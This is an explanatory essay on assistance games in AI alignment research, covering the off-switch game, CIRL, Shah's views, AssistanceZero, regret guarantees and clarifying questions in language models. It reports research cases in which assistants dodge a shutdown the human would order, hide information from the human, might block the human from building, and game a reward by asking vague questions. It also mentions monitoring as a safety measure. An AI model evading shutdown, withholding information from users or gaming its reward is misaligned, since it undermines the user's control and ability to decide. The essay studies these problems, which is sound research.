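In the original off-switch game, Alice knows exactly what the robot's plan is worth to her. In practice, the robot will often have seen things that she hasn't. Scott Emmons, Russell and colleagues have studied this situation, and their results are a problem for the argument that assistance would be safe, because they hold even when the robot's model is correct.

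*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) includes an example about deleting files. Alice's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her assistant gets some code from another program. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which is compatible only with version 1.0, or modern code, which is compatible only with version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it has. Running modern code on version 1.0 crashes the computer and costs 5. Shutting the assistant down scores 0. The other three payoffs in this table are invented:

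| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 3 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for Alice. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she shuts the assistant down, which is worth 0. On version 2.0 it is worth +1, so she lets it run. The average across the two versions is 0.5.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately, before Alice can stop it, and waits only when the code is modern. Alice can then follow the same rule as before, shutting down a waiting assistant on version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and letting it run on version 2.0. The average rises to 1.25, which is the best they can do without talking. The assistant still avoids a shutdown that Alice would have ordered, even though she is perfectly rational and they have exactly the same goal.

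If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and they would average 1.5. More communication never lowers the payoff when both play optimally, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also shows that it doesn't always make the assistant more deferential. Adding a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information can lead an optimal assistant to defer less often.

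An assistant may also have reason to hide things. Laidlaw and colleagues list the removal of incentives for deception as an advantage of assistance games, since the assistant's reward depends on what the user wants and not on the user's approval. This removes one motive, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) identifies others. It uses a model from Shah's 2020 paper in which the human and the assistant each get their own partial observations and choose actions based on everything they have seen and done. In some of these games, the best assistant has to interfere with what the human can see, even when the human plays optimally.

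The robot has another motive to hide information when the human thinks only about the immediate outcome. Suppose Alice can choose tonight between a normal-sized cherry pie and an apple pie twice as big. A normal pie is worth 3 to her in her favourite filling and 2 in the other, and the robot thinks each filling is equally likely to be her favourite. If she can see the sizes, she takes the apple pie even if she prefers cherry, because she then gets 4 from the apple pie and only 3 from the cherry. The robot therefore learns nothing about her taste. If it covers the pies to hide their sizes, she picks her favourite filling. She gets 0.5 less on average tonight, but 0.5 more on average from every pie the robot bakes for her afterwards, because it no longer has to guess which filling she prefers. With ten more pies to bake, a robot that maximises only Alice's reward will cover tonight's pies.

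Alice could remove this motive by choosing the cherry pie in order to teach the robot, as the human does in CIRL. She could also tell it which filling she likes, if the designers have given her a way to do that.

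## Why Shah left assistance, and what has been built since

Shah's main reason for giving up research on assistance was separate from these objections. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most economically valuable work, to come from scaled-up deep learning, and he didn't see how to make deep learning produce an assistive agent. He still called assistance a pretty great framework.

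### A program that nobody designed

If engineers build Alice's robot around a planning algorithm, they can write assistance into the code, including the prior over fillings, the observation model and the search for the best plan. With deep learning, they instead choose a loss function, which scores how badly a program performs, and training searches a huge space of programs for one with a low loss. Shah argued that the intelligent thing is the program this search finds, not the search itself. To get the safety benefits of assistance, that program has to be uncertain about what people want and reduce that uncertainty by observing them.

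Training can't ensure this, because it only constrains what the program does on the training inputs, and many different programs behave identically there. Suppose the robot learned from thousands of pie orders. One program asks about the filling because the answer changes which pie is best. Another has only learned to ask one question whenever somebody mentions pie. Both get perfect scores in training, but when Alice tells the robot to clear her desk, the first program asks about the half-finished letter and the second throws it out. The engineers can add desks to the training data, but they will have the same doubt about any task they haven't included.

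Shah thought that anyone who tried to solve this problem would end up reinventing many of the other directions in alignment research. He would have been excited to work on assistance if AGI had looked likely to come from explicit planning or search. His argument implies that an exact description of the ideal agent is of limited help to someone who can only train an agent. It doesn't favour reward learning, since training on behaviour can't guarantee that a network contains two separate modules either.

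His other reason was that assistance requires tracking an explicit probability for every reward function Alice might have. If she has fifty independent yes-or-no preferences, there are about 10^15 combinations. Shah expected AGI to arrive before anyone developed good techniques for handling distributions that large, and he presented this as a forecast about AI development rather than as a safety problem with assistance.

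Shah had expressed both doubts before the 2020 paper. When he reviewed *Human Compatible* in 2019, he disagreed with what he took to be its picture of future AI research. Russell expected that several conceptual breakthroughs would be necessary, while Shah could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone. In that case, developers would also face the problem of inner alignment, where the trained program may pursue a different goal from the one they trained it for. In another post that year, about AI that coordinates with people, he called assistance games "extremely intractable to solve". Deep reinforcement learning struggled to learn someone's preferences and coordinate with them at the same time, so he suggested studying the two problems separately. He still thought it reasonably likely that assistance would be useful if AI came from learning.

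### Shah's later views and Chan's verdict

By the time of the TalkRL interview, around 2022, Shah was at DeepMind and planned no more direct research on assistance. He still agreed with the paper and intended to keep pushing its point inside the company, but he thought developing algorithms for the paper's mathematics was a less valuable use of his time.

He explained this more fully in an online discussion after ChatGPT and its first competitors had appeared. He divided alignment into two mostly independent problems, deciding what an AI system should do and making it do that. Assistance is an answer to the first and deep learning to the second, so people can use deep learning to solve assistance games, as he and his CHAI colleagues had done on a small scale. He considered the second problem more pressing. He also said that chatbots had turned out to be very "assistance-flavored", which he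 counted as a successful prediction, but he doubted that the CIRL research had done much to cause it, which in hindsight made the research look less useful. He said it was fair to call him mildly against work on assistance games, but not to say that he thought them irrelevant to deep learning. Alex Turner, first author of the 2022 paper on side effects, thought with moderate confidence that they were mostly irrelevant to it.

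Google DeepMind's published strategy also focuses mainly on the second problem. The abstract of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to train the model well, using robust training methods and help with oversight. The second is to limit the damage through monitoring and access control if the training fails. Assistance isn't one of these measures, but uncertainty estimation, which an assistive agent would need, is included as a technique that could make them more effective. In December 2025 Shah, by then the company's head of AGI safety and alignment, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that researchers could already make progress on overseeing superhuman systems and on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

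Chan's 2026 retrospective is harsher. It covers a paper that grew out of a 2017 internship at CHAI, about a person, Alice, who doesn't yet know what she likes. She may have to taste durian to find out whether she enjoys it, and the paper's main result is that a robot that ignores this can stop her from ever finding out. The robot's problem was also harder than in CIRL, because the robot had to estimate what Alice believed about her own tastes. Chan trained a neural network to act as the robot and checked some of the answers with a conventional POMDP solver, which ran for hours.

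Almost nobody in AI safety built on that paper. Chan's main explanation is that assistance games in general were never widely adopted, because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings and weren't very fruitful as theory. By 2022 the default was RLHF, which was much cruder than what CHAI had proposed. It had no human acting alongside the AI and didn't account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. Chan is a reliable source on what the field took up, but the claim that assistance games are too hard to apply is weaker than it would have been a few years earlier.

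### Solving larger games

The original 2016 method for solving a CIRL game quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of things the human might want grows. It turns the game into a single POMDP, in which each action combines the robot's move with a rule that gives the human's move for every goal they might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a kitchen where a human and a robot can each add bread, meat, tomato or nothing. With two possible recipes there are 4² × 4, or 64, of these combined actions, and with ten there are more than four million.

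The human knows which recipe they want, though. Once the planner has worked out how the robot would respond to each move, it can calculate the human's best move for each recipe and ignore all the other rules, so it only has to choose among the robot's four actions. Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut still finds the best policy, and it made exact solvers several orders of magnitude faster. It also works for people who make mistakes, as long as the chance of each move depends on the move's value. But the robot still had to track its belief about the recipe, and published assistance games continued to have fewer than twenty possible goals.

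Laidlaw and colleagues raised that number to about 10^400 with a game in which an assistant helps a human build a house in Minecraft. The house stands in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see a plan of the finished house. Both earn a point when either places or removes a block correctly, and both lose one when either makes a mistake. The researchers tested the assistants on houses not in the training set.

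The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant it trained could build a house from a plan, but gave no help without one. A correct block earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, so the assistant could expect to lose points by building unless it was more than 50% sure. Early in training its guesses were nearly always wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and added extra training signals, it built only about 7% of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks, which the researchers warned could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

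Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by simulating many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Such a search requires information about what the other player will do and how many points each move earns, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. So the researchers trained the network to predict the human's next action and the finished house, as well as to suggest moves and estimate their long-term value, and the search uses all of these outputs. This separates prediction from action during training, but the assistant keeps revising its prediction of the house as it builds, so it isn't the split that Shah criticised.

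For each position in the grid, the network gives a probability for every type of block. That takes 11,000 numbers instead of 10^400, and they are enough to score the next move because the game awards points block by block. This partly answers Shah's worry about large distributions, at least for goals that can be split into separately scored parts. It also helps that the simulator stores the true house and can use it to correct the network's predictions during training, but nobody has a complete plan of what Alice wants from life to use in the same way.

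The assistant also needed a realistic human to train with. Simulated humans trained by reinforcement learning built much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions badly. Those trained to imitate recordings of five people, who had played 18 games between them, predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best simulated humans combined imitation with planning. One of these took 245 actions when it built alone. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, which is comparable to the first stage of training a chatbot, reduced this only to 241. AssistanceZero reduced it to 179 and built about a quarter of the house.

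In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the imitation-trained assistant, AssistanceZero and an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the participant knocked out a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

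This is good evidence that an assistance game can train a useful assistant for a large task. It isn't evidence that assistance beats RLHF, because the comparison didn't include a full RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues argued that standard RLHF doesn't suit the game, since a rater would have to judge, for example, whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. The experiment also leaves Shah's main worry unsettled. In simulation, the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search and let the network choose moves directly, so the help came from a learned program whose reasoning nobody had designed.

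### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero came with no proof of how close it gets to the best possible assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides guarantees for a simpler game, which lasts T rounds. In each round the human learns what they want this time and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. They start with no common language, so if the human puts a red cup on the table to mean cherry, the assistant has to learn that meaning from experience.

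The paper measures success by assistance regret. This compares the total reward the pair collects with what they would have collected under the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward collected)

With α = 1, the pair has to match the best policies. An efficient algorithm can't be expected to achieve that, because even with only twenty possible wants and ten actions for each player, there are 10^30 possible pairs of policies. The researchers found efficient algorithms for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and proved that none exist for a larger α unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists think these two classes of problems are not equal. The algorithms work because the game has diminishing returns, meaning that each response the robot adds is worth less the more useful responses it already has. Good approximation methods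 exist for such problems.

In general, the regret of these algorithms grows as T^(3/4). If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal which policy to use through a string of actions, regret grows only as the square root of T, and no algorithm can improve on that rate except by logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average reward per round after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.1 below the 63% mark without the code and at most 0.01 below it with the code.

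The 63% limit applies to the worst case, and many games will be easier. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm, which Alice won't do. It also requires the assistant to see its reward after every round, but the robot in the pie example never sees its reward. Each round ends after one exchange, so the robot couldn't make the crust in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions with a fixed preference, the situation in Shah's paper, as a problem for future work.

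### Language models and clarifying questions

Most AI assistants that people use are language models. Shah distinguishes how a model is trained from how it behaves, so training on human feedback could still make these models assistive. But in standard RLHF, raters compare single replies. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages clarifying questions, because a question helps only later in the conversation.

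Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably teach models when to ask. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that language-model agents fail in several ways because they don't reliably track their uncertainty about what the user wants. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix this. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

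*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families by showing them a person's plan for stacking blocks and only part of the person's goal. None of the models asked a question, and on average they correctly named the hidden parts of the goal well under half the time. But the prompts told them to name the goals in a single reply, so the lack of questions is weak evidence about what they would do in a real conversation.

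Training on whole conversations might help. Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to turn a chat into an assistance game in which the messages are the actions and theta is a written description of a task. One language model is given this description and plays the user, and another judges at the end whether the assistant has completed the task. The assistant has a reason to ask questions because its reward depends on a description it can't see.

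Training with a simulated user can also teach an agent to ask vague questions. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent earned reward for drawing out information. It learned to ask whether the user had anything else to add, and the cooperative simulated user responded by revealing the next part of the hidden goal. This scored well in training but failed on harder tasks that needed precise questions. This is a small, real example of the problem that worried Shah, in which a program scores well for asking questions but hasn't learned what to ask. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead trains one version of its assistant with a user whose patience runs out after an unknown time, in the hope that the assistant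 will learn to ask the most valuable questions first.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system that applies the assistance game around a language model instead of training the model to play it. The model writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weighs each one against the conversation so far. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better its response would be after hearing them. It asks a question only if the improvement is worth the trouble to the user.

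Suppose Alice asks for a pie recipe without naming a filling, and the assistant has a 1/3 chance of guessing the one she wants. The right recipe is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each question subtracts 0.1. If the conversation ends once the assistant sends a recipe, guessing is worth 0.33 on average and asking first is worth 0.9. If Alice can correct a wrong guess, which also subtracts 0.1, guessing is worth 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9, or about 0.93, so the assistant should send a recipe without asking.

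In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences and asked roughly a fifth as many questions as a model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked by about six points. When users could easily correct it, asking often gained nothing, and REVOIR's estimates reflected this. The users in these tests were also language models, and REVOIR looks only a step or so ahead, so it wouldn't plan a long evening's cooking around Alice's return. Even so, the results show that people can get some assistive behaviour from a language model without training it to reason that way. The quality of that behaviour still depends on the model's guesses about people.

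*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which Dragan co-wrote, describes a writing and coding assistant that never tries to infer the user's goal. It learns to fill in text only while the continuation is predictable to another language model, and then to stop, so the user doesn't have to write the boilerplate but still makes the important decisions. In Alice's kitchen, a robot built on this principle would make the crust and leave the filling to her.
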